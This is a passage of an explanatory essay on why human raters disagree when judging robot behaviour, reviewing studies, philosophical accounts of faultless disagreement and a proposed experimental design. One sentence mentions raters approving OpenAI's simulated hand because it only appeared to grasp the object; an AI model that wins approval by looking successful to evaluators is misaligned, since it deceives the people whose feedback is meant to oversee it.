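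The gains on SocNav1 look small because the scene alone already predicted the scores well. Its 12 raters had similar backgrounds and followed shared guidelines, and they agreed fairly closely about the drawings. The typical error fell from about 13 points to 11 on their 100-point slider. But StARS removed about a quarter of the remaining squared error on both datasets, so SocNav1's raters may also have had personal standards, though these mattered less than the large differences between scenes.

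### Taste or habit?

A better prediction does not prove that raters want different things from a robot. Anna may simply give high scores to everything. The rater offset captures this habit, but Ozbey and colleagues did not test a version that added only the offset, so we can't tell from the paper how much of the gain comes from it.

Differences in raters' habitual levels could account for much of the improvement on MannersDB+. The squared error fell by 0.40 (1.26² − 1.09²). If raters' habitual levels differed with a standard deviation of 0.63 points (the square root of 0.40), correcting for them perfectly would produce the whole improvement. That spread is plausible on a five-point scale. In the handwriting study by Kenan and colleagues, participants' average ratings of the same letters differed by as much as 46 points out of 100.

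Some of the gain may come from information about the scenes rather than the raters. StARS learns separate numbers for each scene, which the scene-only models lack. Ozbey and colleagues split the annotations at random, so the training data usually included one or two other people's scores for a scene in the test. If those people scored a scene unusually low, StARS could lower its prediction for everyone. A fairer comparison would let the scene-only models learn numbers for each scene too, so that they lacked only the rater's identity.

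An offset matters less in pairwise comparisons. If Anna gives two actions 5 and 4, and Ben gives them 3 and 2, their scores differ by two points for each action, but they would choose the same one. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the Bradley–Terry prediction either. In the example with the child, only the personal match made Ben prefer a different action from Anna. If StARS predicted each rater's choices better than a model without rater profiles, that would be much stronger evidence of differing tastes.

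Ozbey and colleagues conclude that rater profiles improve the selection of appropriate actions, but their tests measured how closely predicted scores matched actual ones. They did not report how often the action predicted to score highest was the one the rater had scored highest. This test would be impossible on SocNav1 because each scene has only one score from a given rater.

The offset doesn't capture every scoring habit. Some people use scores from 1 to 5, while others stay between 2 and 4. StARS can learn this difference through the personal match, so even a gain beyond the offset might come partly from scoring habits.

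If Anna always gives high scores, her scoring is consistent, not random, and knowing that a score is hers helps predict it. But if she merely avoids the bottom of the scale, a robot would be wrong to infer that she is more tolerant.

### Asking the same person twice

For *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang and colleagues asked people to choose between actions instead of scoring them, which avoids the effect of scoring habits. Ten participants considered 1,800 scenarios, each with a picture and five reasonable actions for a robot, and picked one or more that they preferred. The researchers chose the ten from 20 recruits because their answers differed most on a 78-item questionnaire about age, personality, trust in robots, empathy and similar traits. Their disagreements may therefore be larger than those of a typical group.

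Zhang and colleagues estimate noise from the 20 repeated scenarios, which contain 100 yes-or-no decisions per person, and do not treat differences between participants as error. When averaging results across participants, they give more weight to people who answered the repeated scenarios more consistently.

Unlike a filter based on the group average, this keeps participants with unusual but steady preferences. However, the paper doesn't report any participant's consistency score, so readers can't tell how much noise there was.

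The researchers also measure agreement between people differently, so the two scores would not be directly comparable. If Anna and Ben each choose from five actions, and Anna picks 1 and 2 while Ben picks 2 and 3, they make the same decision on three of the five, or 60%. But the measure for pairs of people counts only selected actions and gives 2 × 1 / (2 + 2), or 50%. To separate preference from noise, researchers would need to use one measure for both comparisons and check whether people match their own earlier answers more often than they match other people's.

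Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a participant's questionnaire could help 18 AI models predict that person's choices. Half of a model's score measures how much its predicted actions overlap with the person's choices, and the other half measures whether at least one prediction was right. All 18 models scored higher with the questionnaire, by 2 to 17 percentage points. The best Qwen model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 64.1% to 73.9%.

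These gains use the best of ten versions of the profile, which the researchers picked after seeing the results for each participant and model. This inflates the scores, though only slightly for Qwen3.5-27B. Its plain average across the ten participants is 72.5% when it always gets the complete profile, compared with 63.9% without a profile.

A bigger problem is that a profile may change how many actions a model picks. If a participant likes two of the five actions, a model that guesses one at random scores 33% on average, while a model that guesses three at random scores 69%. In one example in the paper, a model chose one action without a profile and three with it. The results for participant 8 also suggest that the content of the profile may not matter much. Qwen3.5-27B scored 72% for this person without a profile and between 83% and 84% with any one of nine traits. The researchers could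 have tested whether the models had learned anything about the individual by giving the models someone else's profile. If this had helped just as much, the improvement would not show that traits predict preferences.

Across all 45 pairs of participants, people with similar trust in robots tended to choose more similar actions, but people who were similarly conscientious or extraverted tended to choose less similar ones. With only ten participants, a few unusual people could have produced these patterns.

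### Age and gender explain little

A much larger study, *The Influence Of Demographic Variation On The Perception Of Industrial Robot Movements* (Hostettler, 2024), found that a person's background is a weak predictor of which robot movements they prefer. Hostettler showed 930 people videos of an industrial robot arm. For each of five qualities, participants saw two versions of a movement and chose the one they preferred. Hostettler then tried to predict their choices from their gender, age, location, education, experience with robots and affinity for technology.

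| Quality | More popular version | Variation explained | Did the majority differ between groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | From the side | 2.0% | No |
| Range of movement | Large | 1.5% | No |
| Rotation | Conventional | 0.6% | No |
| Smoothness | Smooth | 5.2% | No |
| Speed | Nearly even | 4.4% | Yes, by gender and age |

The percentages are approximate (they are the higher of two estimates in the paper), but all are small. For smoothness, men's odds of choosing the nervous version were 1.66 times women's, and people in Europe and North America were less likely to choose it than people in Africa, but most people in every group preferred the smooth version.

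Speed was the only quality for which the majority preference differed between groups. Among men, 57% preferred the fast movement, while 57% of women preferred the slow one. Of participants aged 30 or under, 54% chose fast, compared with 44% of older participants. Predicting someone's preference from their gender is therefore only slightly more accurate than guessing. On these figures, a randomly chosen man and woman would disagree about speed 51% of the time, compared with 49% for two randomly chosen men.

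This doesn't contradict StARS, which learns about raters from their earlier scores, not their age or gender. Two women of the same age can have lasting but opposite tastes, so a trainer would not capture the range of individual preferences just by recruiting equal numbers of men and women.

The study also doesn't show that the rest of the disagreement is a matter of taste, because participants judged each pair only once and had to choose one version. An even split on speed could mean that half of them strongly prefer fast movements, or that most hardly care and would choose differently if asked again.

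### Personal choices without a consensus

Scheunemann, Cuijpers and Salge (2020), in *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior*, had 36 people interact with a small spherical robot on a round table. Participants could nudge the robot with a wand. They met three versions of it, which looked identical and behaved similarly. The versions differed in whether they sensed the wand's distance and whether they adapted to what was happening. After each meeting, participants rated the robot on several scales, including warmth and competence. At the end, they said which version they would like to interact with again.

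No version was a clear favourite. Eleven people chose one, seven chose another, 13 chose the third and five had no preference. From these totals alone, people might appear to have chosen at random.

Participants' own ratings helped predict their choices. Of the 29 people who had a preference and rated one version warmest, 17 chose that version. For competence, the figure was 17 of 28. If ratings and choices had been unrelated, about ten people in each case would have chosen their top-rated version. The association was statistically significant for warmth (p = 0.033) and competence (p = 0.007), but not for any other scale, including likeability.

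The evidence is modest because Scheunemann and colleagues tested nine predictors, and neither warmth nor competence has a p-value below about 0.006, the limit under a strict correction for nine tests. They had singled out these two from earlier research, so correcting for only two tests may be fairer. Only competence would meet that limit of 0.025. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since someone may have rated one version as warm because they enjoyed playing with it.

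If the association is real, these participants may have disagreed less about what they wanted than their choices suggest. Anna and Ben could share a standard, such as wanting a warm robot, but pick different versions because each found a different one warmer. They may also have seen different behaviour, because the robot responded to each person's movements. The version Anna picked might have rolled towards her wand but away from Ben's.

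## When is the criterion underspecified, and when do people want different things?

Raters can give consistent, distinctive scores without wanting anything unusual from a robot, because they may read the question in their own way every time. Suppose Ben always marks a robot down for moving at a perfectly even speed. He may dislike that movement. Or the form may ask how "natural" the robot was, and he may take this to mean "like a person", even though he would happily live with a robot that moves evenly. StARS would learn the same profile for him in both cases, so a trainer has to look at what the question left open to tell them apart.

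### What a quality word leaves open

A word like "gentle" may have no fixed threshold. If a robot puts down a plate with a faint clink, Anna and Ben can agree on how loud it was but not on whether the robot was gentle. Numbered scales don't solve this, because someone still has to decide where "good" begins. Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation*, used the followers' ratings of the robot guide in the virtual warehouse to train a model that predicts whether a follower would find the robot competent. They counted scores of 4 and 5 as high and 1 to 3 as low, so a follower who chose 3 to mean "good enough" ended up in the same group as one who chose 1.

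A word may also cover several features without giving them weights. Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026), in *RESONATE*, a testbed for robots that move among people, define safety as the ability to avoid collisions, near-collisions and intrusions into personal space. Suppose robot A has one near-collision and spends 2 seconds in someone's personal space, while robot B has no near-collision but spends 12 seconds there. If a rater thinks a near-collision is as bad as t seconds of intrusion, the totals are:

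robot A: t + 2

robot B: 12

Robot A is safer if t is less than 10. If Anna uses t = 5 and Ben uses t = 30, they will rank the robots in opposite orders, and the definition doesn't specify which value to use. A pairwise comparison, which avoids the problem of thresholds, wouldn't help here.

To judge whether a robot moves naturally, raters have to compare it with something. A wheeled robot that glides at constant speed moves naturally for a machine on wheels, but no person walks like that. Unless the rating form specifies whether to compare the robot with people or with similar robots, one rater can give it a 5 and another a 2 even though they agree about what they saw.

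Finally, the question may not specify a purpose or whose experience counts, as with the nearest and farthest pedestrians in *Point of View*. The purpose matters when people rate surprise, which can be good or bad depending on the context. Diehl and colleagues left out the warehouse followers' surprise ratings for this reason. If the robot stops suddenly, a follower who then sees a forklift coming round the corner may be glad, while one who sees an empty aisle may be annoyed. Both could truthfully rate the stop as very surprising, so a trainer could not tell from their ratings whether to reward it.

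### The same word on different forms

Published rating forms have all these gaps, and they also define the same words differently. This is true even of *Metrics vs Surveys* and the testbed, which share a lead author and took their rated qualities from the same earlier study of a navigation system.

| | *Metrics vs Surveys* | Trepella and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | Level of social disturbance along the robot's path | Compliance with expected social norms |
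| Smoothness of the path | Called "smoothness" | Called "naturalness" |
| Avoidance foresight | Adjusting in advance to avoid possible collisions | Predicting people's paths and responding to unexpected changes |

Imagine that people in a corridor keep to the right, but someone is standing on the right-hand side reading a noticeboard. A robot that squeezes past on the right obeys the norm but disturbs that person, while one that crosses to the left breaks the norm but disturbs nobody. Which robot is friendlier depends on which form the rater has. The earlier definition also leaves the direction of the scale unclear, since a high "level of social disturbance" would normally be bad, but the researchers treat a high friendliness score as good.

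The definitions of foresight differ less, but the difference can still change a rating. A robot that fails to anticipate a person and then dodges skilfully at the last moment deserves some credit under the later definition and hardly any under the earlier one.

"Naturalness" also doesn't always mean smoothness. Dong and colleagues asked raters how similar the Walker robot's behaviour was to a human's, which they called "humanness", and a reader could easily take this to be the same quality as naturalness. A smooth glide would score well under the testbed's definition of naturalness but badly on humanness.

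Even "smooth" leaves room for interpretation. In the testbed, eight control programs each drove the same robot through eight scenarios five times, and 30 people who had taken part rated what it did. Trepella and colleagues also measured how much the robot turned in total, as a numerical score for smoothness. These are the results for four of the programs when the robot set off behind someone walking the same way:

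| Program | Total turning, in full circles | Time to goal | Naturalness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWA, a standard planner | 0.4 | 14 s | 3.80 |
| SFM-DWA, the same planner with a cost for disturbing people | 1.4 | 50 s | 1.40 |
| SFM, which treats people as repelling forces | 3.9 | 14 s | 3.40 |
| ORCA, which avoids collisions by geometry alone | 5.1 | 21 s | 3.25 |

ORCA made the robot turn more than three times as much as SFM-DWA, yet participants found its movement much more natural. They may have been reacting to the slowness of SFM-DWA, which took 50 seconds to cover about five metres. If so, they may have ignored the definition and used "natural" in their own way. Or they may have followed it and counted halting progress as unsmooth, in which case the turning score leaves out part of what smoothness means to them. The evidence is limited because there were only five runs per program,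 and the turning and time figures leave out the two runs in which SFM-DWA failed. But *Metrics vs Surveys* similarly found that participants' smoothness ratings were related to the time the robot took and not clearly related to total turning.

A question on a rating form can also stop making sense in a particular scene. The earlier study asked how well the robot moved without people noticing it, but dropped this question for a scenario in which someone deliberately followed the robot and blocked its way. When the mismatch is less obvious and the question stays on the form, raters have to decide for themselves what it means, and they may decide differently.

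### What if each rater knew how the other used the word?

Suppose Anna and Ben each learn exactly what the other means by "gentle". Whether they should still disagree depends on what kind of word "gentle" is, and philosophers have several accounts of this.

A word is vague when ordinary use doesn't fix where it stops applying. Sassoon's *Restricted Quantification over Tastes* uses a theory of vagueness to analyse words like "tasty". On this theory, a statement is true if it is true on every way of making the word precise that the context allows. Suppose the context allows the upper limit for a "gentle" pull to free a cup to be anywhere between 10 and 20 newtons. A 5-newton pull is then gentle under every limit and a 25-newton pull under none. The 15-newton pull in the tea handover is gentle under some limits but not others, so neither "gentle" nor "not gentle" is simply true of it.

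If vagueness is the whole problem, learning each other's limits should end the dispute. Anna would see that Ben set his limit at 12 newtons and she set hers at 18, and that both fit ordinary English. They could then choose a shared limit by tossing a coin. If Ben refuses because he doesn't want robots that people have to tug at, he cares where the limit is, so vagueness can't be the only reason he disagrees with Anna.

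Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, describes words whose meaning people should keep disputing. He imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. One team specialises in speed, and others in direction, height, swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it the champion because they think it plays the game best, so they are also disputing what playing well means. Gallie thinks that "art", "democracy" and "social justice" work like this. People use such words to praise an achievement that has several parts, which they can rank differently by importance. What counts as an achievement can also change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict, and people who use the word know that others use it differently.

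Gallie points out that disclosing these different uses does not end the dispute. Each side still argues that its own use is right, and its arguments can be reasonable even if they never convince everyone. Recognising this might improve the debate, since each side would have reason to treat the other's use as a lasting source of criticism. He admits that it might also lead some people to stop arguing and use force.

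Gallie adds two conditions to distinguish a real contest from a confusion in which people use one word for two things. Everyone must recognise the authority of the same original example, and it must be plausible that competition between the uses helps to sustain or develop what that example achieved. For a robot in a corridor, the example might be a considerate pedestrian. If Anna and Ben both have this pedestrian in mind, but she stresses keeping out of people's way and he stresses making one's intentions clear, they are contesting what it means to be considerate. If Anna is thinking of a pedestrian and Ben of a quiet, well-made machine, they may be talking about different things.

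"Socially appropriate" meets most of Gallie's conditions, but his account may not fit people who fill in rating forms, because they work alone and often don't know that anyone reads the question differently. It is a better fit for designers, users and regulators who argue about how a robot should behave than for a crowd worker who has five seconds for each pair of clips.

### Can both raters be right?

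Disagreements about taste may be faultless, meaning that A believes something, B believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake (Kölbel, 2004, *Faultless Disagreement*). In Kölbel's example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso and Felicity thinks the reverse, although both know the paintings well and have thought about them carefully.

There is a short argument that two raters can't disagree without one of them being mistaken. Suppose Anna believes that a handover was gentle and Ben believes that it wasn't. The handover either was gentle or wasn't, so one of them believes something false. Believing something false is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake, even if nobody can find out which.

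Claiming that Anna and Ben are only reporting their own preferences would avoid this conclusion, but it would also mean that they are not contradicting each other. *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste* (Lasersohn, 2005) compares two conversations. If John says that he is a doctor and Mary replies, "No, I'm not a doctor", her "no" is odd, because both statements can be true. If John says that the chili is tasty and Mary replies that it isn't, her "no" makes sense. A theory that translates both remarks about the chili into "tasty for me" cannot explain the difference.

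Kölbel and Lasersohn both conclude that the truth of such a claim depends on whose perspective we assess it from. On this view, Anna and Ben disagree about the same claim, and each can be right from their own perspective. Kölbel counts a belief as a mistake if it is untrue from the believer's own perspective, rather than simply untrue. Ben can still be wrong by his own standard, for example if he has forgotten how hard the man had to pull.

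Anna and Ben should then go on contradicting each other even if each knows exactly how the other uses the word, and neither has to give way. *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* treats this as a weakness of the view, because disagreement is normally a reason to check our own opinion, but a faultless disagreement never rationally requires either person to revise theirs.

A majority can't settle the matter either. In Lasersohn's example, Mary has just ridden a roller coaster and hated it, and John won't convince her that it was fun by showing her survey results. If 90 of 100 raters call a handover gentle, that doesn't show that the other 10 are wrong, unless the question was whether most people would call it gentle.

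Taste and vagueness might also look different in the data. Kölbel says that in borderline cases of vague words, people do not know what to say or how they could find out, whereas they have no difficulty deciding whether they find sardines tasty. If he is right, raters should hesitate over a borderline handover and perhaps answer differently when they see it again, while raters with different tastes should answer readily and consistently. This is only a rough guide, because someone may also hesitate between two things they like equally.

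The word on a rating form doesn't establish whether raters disagree because the criterion is underspecified or because they want different things. Davies (2021), in *Faultless Disagreement Contextualism*, argues against the common assumption that people can disagree without either being wrong only if they use a special kind of word. A researcher therefore can't settle the matter by sorting a questionnaire into factual words such as "safe" and matters of taste such as "friendly". It is better to clarify the question and see how raters respond.

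### A test in two steps

In *Disagreements*, Cohnitz and Marques distinguish disagreements that seem faultless from those that seem merely verbal. An experimenter can look for this difference by spelling out the question and then asking which version matters.

In the tea handover, the original question was whether the robot was gentle. The experimenter could replace it with two others:

- Did the arm approach slowly and stop short of the man's chest?
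- Did the man need more than 10 newtons to free the cup?

Anna and Ben answer yes to both new questions. They had disagreed because "gentle" did not specify whether the tug counted, so the criterion was underspecified. If they had still disagreed about one of the new questions, its wording might have needed more work, or one of them might have missed something or made a mistake.

The experimenter then asks which version the robot should follow. If Anna says, "I only looked at the arm, but of course the tug matters", the disagreement is over. If she wants a robot that grips the cup firmly and Ben wants one that lets go easily, they have different standards. Raters may both interpret the original question differently and have different standards, and clarifying the wording makes the difference in standards easier to see.

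This follow-up question can be underspecified too. Anna may be imagining a busy café and Ben a care home, so the experimenter has to name the setting and the people. Anna and Ben may also expect different results from the same grip. If Anna wants a firm grip only because she thinks a light one would spill the tea, she and Ben may want the same thing and disagree about a fact. The experimenter could ask them to assume that both grips spill equally often, and see whether they still choose differently.

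If the criterion is a threshold, the experimenter can fix the limit at 10 newtons, check that all raters apply it the same way, and then ask them whether 10 is the right number. Some raters will accept any reasonable limit, but others will insist on their own. A trainer who chose a different limit would overrule only the second group.

### Is there always a missing fact?

Someone could object that Anna and Ben would agree if they weren't missing some piece of information. This is often true. For example, Ben may dislike the tug because he thinks it hurt, and drop his complaint when the man says it didn't.

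But it needs more support as a claim about every disagreement. One version holds that there is a truth about whether the handover was gentle, and that one of the raters has failed to grasp it. *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* (Hu, 2020) defends a related view, that one person in such a dispute may believe something false even though both followed the proper norm for forming beliefs. Kölbel finds views like this puzzling. If someone understands the word, has all the relevant evidence and reasons without error, it is hard to see how they could still form a false belief, or how their method was flawless if they did.

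An experimenter does not have to settle whether there is a hidden truth about gentleness. Even if there is, no camera or force sensor would reveal it, and showing raters more of the scene would not make them agree. Anyone who blames the disagreement on missing evidence should be able to name a missing fact, show it to the raters and predict whose answer will change. If they can't name one, the experimenter can't act on their claim.

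Disagreements about safety seem to fit the objection better, because raters may differ over the chance of an accident. But Kölbel notes that, on a common view of probability, two people who share all their evidence can still reasonably disagree about whether, say, Brazil will probably win the World Cup, because they started with different expectations. More evidence would often narrow such a disagreement, but for a rare accident there may never be enough.

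New material can also change a rater's mind without supplying a missing fact. Gallie describes a wavering supporter of one bowling team who sees a rival team play superbly and changes sides. Watching them, she sees more fully what she had always admired in the original example, although other spectators see the same play and are merely impressed. A rater might come to care about easy release after watching a robot that does it very well. An experimenter who counts every change of answer as a correction would overestimate how much evidence was missing.

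### Does a precise definition change the question?

A precise definition could also produce agreement only because raters are now answering a different question. Gallie distinguishes discovering a meaning everyone can accept from proposing one that people agree to follow instead of continuing to argue. Kölbel objects on similar grounds to translating "Matisse is better" into "I prefer Matisse". If someone judges on Monday that Matisse is better and changes their mind on Wednesday, they can say that Monday's judgement was false, but it is still true that they preferred Matisse on Monday.

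Suppose a hospital defines a gentle touch as one with a peak force below 10 newtons. Anna and Ben can then both see from a force graph that the 3-newton tap on the patient's forearm passes and the 12-newton press fails. But Ben, who preferred the slower press, can still say that the tap wasn't gentle, so the definition doesn't resolve their disagreement about gentleness.

This is a good objection to anyone who reports agreement on the new question as agreement on the old one. It does not defeat the test, because raters are asked to judge the definitions as well as apply them. An experimenter can also look for behaviour that meets a definition but that raters refuse to call gentle, as Ben does with the tap. Many such cases would show that the definition leaves out something people care about.

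A hospital sometimes has good reason to replace the question of whether a robot is gentle with a limit on its force. Engineers need a limit they can check, and staff may care more about having a dependable rule than about capturing everything that "gentle" means. Kölbel allows that people may simply be negotiating what the rules for a concept should be. A hospital that sets such a limit should present it as a decision and record who disagreed. Ben's complaint would still be useful to the engineers, because a robot that stays below 10 newtons can startle every patient it touches.

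## Which experiments separate missing evidence from an underspecified criterion?

Spelling out the question can show why Anna and Ben disagree about one handover. But a trainer with thousands of ratings also needs to know how much disagreement better evidence would remove, and how much a clearer question would remove. To measure this, an experimenter has to change the evidence and the question separately, and then together.

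### Four groups of raters

The experimenter first chooses the behaviours, such as 200 recorded handovers, and prepares two versions of the evidence. The limited version is a video from one camera. The full version adds the other camera views, the positions and speeds of the robot and the person, a graph of the contact force and a description of the task.

The question also has two versions. The first is just whether the handover was gentle. The second also defines "gentle" in measurable terms, for example that the arm must stop at least 20 centimetres from the person's chest and that the person must need no more than 10 newtons to free the cup.

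This gives four conditions. Each rater should see only one, assigned at random. A rater who has seen a force graph can't forget it when they go back to the video, and one who has read the definition may keep applying it when the form no longer includes it. Using new handovers in each condition doesn't fully solve this, because someone who has studied 100 force graphs may have learned what a hard tug looks like on video.

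If raters are scarce, the same people can judge the handovers twice, as long as they go from less information to more. They would all start with one camera view and the word without its definition. Some would then get the full evidence and others the definition. A third group should judge the handovers again with nothing added, because being asked twice may be enough to change someone's answer.

Within each group, everyone judges the same handovers. The experimenter also mixes in two kinds of extra item:

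- **Repeats** show a handover again much later, to measure how often raters contradict themselves.
- **Control items** have an answer that a sensor can check, such as which of two arms moved faster. If one group gets more of these wrong, its raters may be less careful or its display may be harder to read. Groups with force graphs also need a control question about force, to check that they can read the graphs.

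### A worked example

Suppose the experiment gave these results, which are invented. Each figure is the share of rater pairs who gave different answers about the same handover, averaged over all handovers.

| | Bare word | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| One camera | 35% | 30% |
| Full evidence | 28% | 10% |

The effect of the evidence depends on which change comes first. Adding full evidence to the bare word removes 7 points of disagreement (35 − 28), but adding it after the definition removes 20 (30 − 10). Similarly, the definition removes 5 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes second. One way to divide the credit is to average the two orders:

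evidence: (7 + 20) / 2 = 13.5 points

criterion: (5 + 18) / 2 = 11.5 points

These add up to 25 points, the whole drop from 35% to 10%. This kind of average is called a Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members.

However, the averages don't show that 13 of the 25 points disappear only when raters have both the evidence and the definition (25 − 7 − 5). One camera can't show whether the man pulled with more than 10 newtons, so raters who have only the definition must guess. A force graph is little help to raters who don't know whether the pull counts. A trainer who could make only one of the changes would therefore remove 7 or 5 points, not 13.5 or 11.5.

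Raters who have both the full evidence and the clarified definition still disagree 10% of the time. If they contradict themselves on 6% of the cases they rate twice, random slips account for about 6 of those 10 percentage points. The other 4 or so come from differing standards or from gaps in the definition that nobody noticed.

Those 4 points may not include all the differences in standards. Raters given the definition have to use a limit of 10 newtons even if they would have chosen 15, so some of the disagreement it removed may have come from differing standards that it overrode. Asking raters afterwards whether 10 newtons is the right limit would help to show how much of it did.

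### What other results would mean

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Full evidence lowers disagreement with either question, and the definition adds little | Missing evidence |
| The definition lowers disagreement with either level of evidence, and more evidence adds little | Underspecified criterion, or differing standards that the definition overrode |
| Disagreement falls much only when raters have both | The definition depends on facts that one camera doesn't show |
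| Neither change helps much, and raters rarely contradict themselves | Differing standards, or a definition that leaves the disputed point open |
| Neither change helps much, and raters contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other | Inconsistency |
| Full evidence raises disagreement with the bare word but not with the definition | Raters weigh the new facts differently |
| Full evidence raises both disagreement and self-contradiction, whichever question raters get | Too much information |
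| The definition raises disagreement with one camera but lowers it with full evidence | Raters with one camera are guessing at what the definition asks |

More evidence can increase disagreement without being harmful. Suppose Anna and Ben watch a handover filmed from behind the man, and both call it gentle. A force graph then reveals a 15-newton tug, and Ben changes his answer. They had agreed only because they had both missed the tug. An experimenter who wanted only agreement would show raters only the camera view, and a robot trained on their ratings would learn to tug.

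Full evidence can also settle some disputes while creating others. If it settles 20 and creates 20, the total won't change, so the experimenter should also compare the groups handover by handover.

### An experiment with three of the four groups

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, ran most of this design on text instead of robots. Crowd workers rated how closely two words were related or how toxic a Wikipedia comment was, with 50 items for each task. One group saw only the items. A second group also saw some context, either an example sentence for each word or the earlier comment that the rated one replied to. A third group saw no context but received extra guidelines written by other workers who had discussed their disagreements. Each group had 25 workers, who took part in only one condition per task, and each item got about five ratings per condition.

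Workers marked a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, Anna marks 0.7 to 0.8 and Ben marks 0.2 to 0.3. Both are sure, and they disagree. If Anna marks 0.2 to 0.8 and Ben marks 0.3 to 0.9, both are unsure, and they mostly agree about which scores are acceptable. If they had to give single scores, they might pick 0.75 and 0.3 in either case. Chen and Zhang call the average width of the ranges ambiguity. They measure disagreement by how much the ranges overlap, after adjusting for wide ranges overlapping more by chance.

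Each remedy helped most with the problem it was meant for. On the most ambiguous tenth of the items, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. On the tenth with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Each tenth contains only five items per task, and items picked for extreme scores usually get less extreme scores when new people rate them. But that effect should have made both remedies look effective, and on each set of items only the matching remedy produced a statistically significant reduction.

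Across all 50 items, context still reduced ambiguity, but average disagreement rose by 2.1% for word pairs and 3.5% for comments. Neither rise was significant at the strict level Chen and Zhang had set in advance. They suggest that a comment's context may have brought out different ideas of what "toxic" means. Context could also make raters less sure, as when the pair "bank" and "money" became more ambiguous with an example sentence about someone sitting on the bank of a river. Chen and Zhang consider this useful because the raters had probably not thought of that meaning before.

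No group had both the context and the guidelines, so the experiment can't show how well they work together. In the invented example, a researcher without the fourth group would see the evidence remove 7 points and the definition 5, and might conclude that neither could reduce the other 23, although the two together leave only 10. The word task offers a hint of a similar effect. On the most disputed pairs, the guidelines lowered disagreement but made raters less sure of their own answers. Chen and Zhang suspect that raters began considering more meanings of each word and, without context, could not choose between them.

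### Asking raters what they lack

Raters can sometimes identify the problem themselves. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) proposes a measure of ambiguity for tasks in which people can answer "can't solve". The measure extends quadratic entropy, the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ. A form for rating robots could split "can't solve" into "I can't see enough" and "I don't know what you mean by gentle". The experimenter could then show the missing view to half of the raters who chose the first answer and check whether agreement rises more in that half than in the other.

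Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, asked crowd workers to choose from a list of reasons why people might disagree. In one task, workers decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, without a definition of sarcasm. In the other, they used an official definition to decide whether a sentence expressed that someone had lived or died in a certain place. Before discussion, 49% of workers in the place task blamed missing context, compared with 4% in the sarcasm task. The most distinctive reason in the sarcasm task was contradictory evidence (43%, against 18% in the place task). After discussing the cases, 43% of workers in the sarcasm task blamed a fuzzy definition of sarcasm.

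These reasons are useful clues, but raters can be wrong about why they disagree. The instructions for the task about places told workers not to guess, and to answer that a sentence did not express the relation if it didn't contain enough information. So at least some of the workers who wanted more context had probably misunderstood the question. After discussion, only 24% blamed missing context. This isn't fully comparable with the earlier 49%, because at first only workers who expected disagreement gave reasons.

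The workers were also poor at predicting disagreement. Their accuracy was 61% in the task about places, where guessing would give 50%, and no better than guessing in the one about sarcasm.

Raters also can't ask for evidence they don't know exists. The people who approved of OpenAI's simulated hand thought they had seen it grasp the object, so they had no reason to request a side view. They would probably have been confident in their mistake and marked a narrow range of scores too. Asking raters what they need therefore works best alongside a group that gets the full evidence whether or not they ask for it.

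### Discussion followed by private rating

If Anna tells Ben why she called a handover gentle, he may notice something he had missed or realise that she understood the question differently. Schaekermann and colleagues tested how often such conversations end a disagreement. They put workers into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. The workers used pseudonyms and discussed each case in writing over two rounds. Each then answered again, choosing one of the original categories or "irresolvable", before seeing the others' final answers. The researchers counted a case as resolved if all three chose the same original category.

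They analysed 308 groups, a third of which had lost a member, leaving two people who disagreed. Groups were less likely to resolve a case if more of their members blamed a fuzzy definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. According to the researchers' statistical model, a group that would otherwise have a 50% chance of resolving a case would have about a 19% chance if every member blamed a fuzzy definition, and about a 10% chance if every member blamed personal taste. Groups whose members blamed missing context were not clearly more or less likely to agree, but when they did agree, their answer was more likely to be correct.

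The direction of cause is uncertain because workers named these reasons after the discussion. Someone who has just failed to persuade two strangers may then decide that the matter is subjective.

Schaekermann and colleagues tested whether discussion itself made a difference by comparing workers who discussed their answers with others who reconsidered alone or after only seeing how people had voted. Accuracy improved significantly only among workers who had a discussion. The cases were about places, and the researchers knew the right answers. The result suggests that the arguments helped, but it can't show whether discussing gentleness makes anyone more accurate, since questions about gentleness may have no agreed right answer.

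A robot experiment could use the same procedure and also record whether raters changed their minds because they learned a new fact or because they came to understand the question differently.

Ben may also give in because he is outnumbered. Schaekermann and colleagues checked for this in the groups that began two against one. About half of these groups settled on the majority's original answer, which the researchers take as evidence that workers did not simply follow the majority. But the other half includes groups that stayed divided, so the majority could still have prevailed in most of the groups that reached agreement.

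The payments may also have encouraged conformity, because the researchers promised a bonus for each case in which everyone in the group chose the experts' answer, which could be "irresolvable". In a robot study, it would be better to pay people the same whether or not they agree. The experimenter could also ask Ben to rate new handovers privately a week later. If Anna convinced him that the tug matters, he should still count it, but if he only gave in, he will probably go back to his old way of judging.

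### Pointing out what raters overlook

Raters can miss facts that are on the screen. In *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), 42 people compared videos of a simulated robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin. Half used an ordinary interface with two videos side by side. The other half used the FARPLS interface, which also has buttons that replay important moments, such as collisions, and graphs that show when a trajectory has an unusual feature, such as a high contact force. It starts with pairs that differ in many ways, so that people quickly see the range of behaviour. Everyone compared 105 different pairs and repeated ten of them.

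People using FARPLS gave the same answer on 89% of repeats, compared with 79% for the ordinary interface (p = 0.0046). In interviews afterwards, 18 of the 21 people who used the ordinary interface said they had not considered power use, and 14 said they had not considered contact force, neither of which the videos show. But eight had overlooked the angle between the gripper and the can, and seven had overlooked the robot's speed, although both were visible. People using the ordinary interface were not significantly less confident in their answers than those using FARPLS.

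Raters who have all the evidence on screen may still disagree because of missing evidence if they notice different details. The control items should therefore include some details that are visible but easy to miss.

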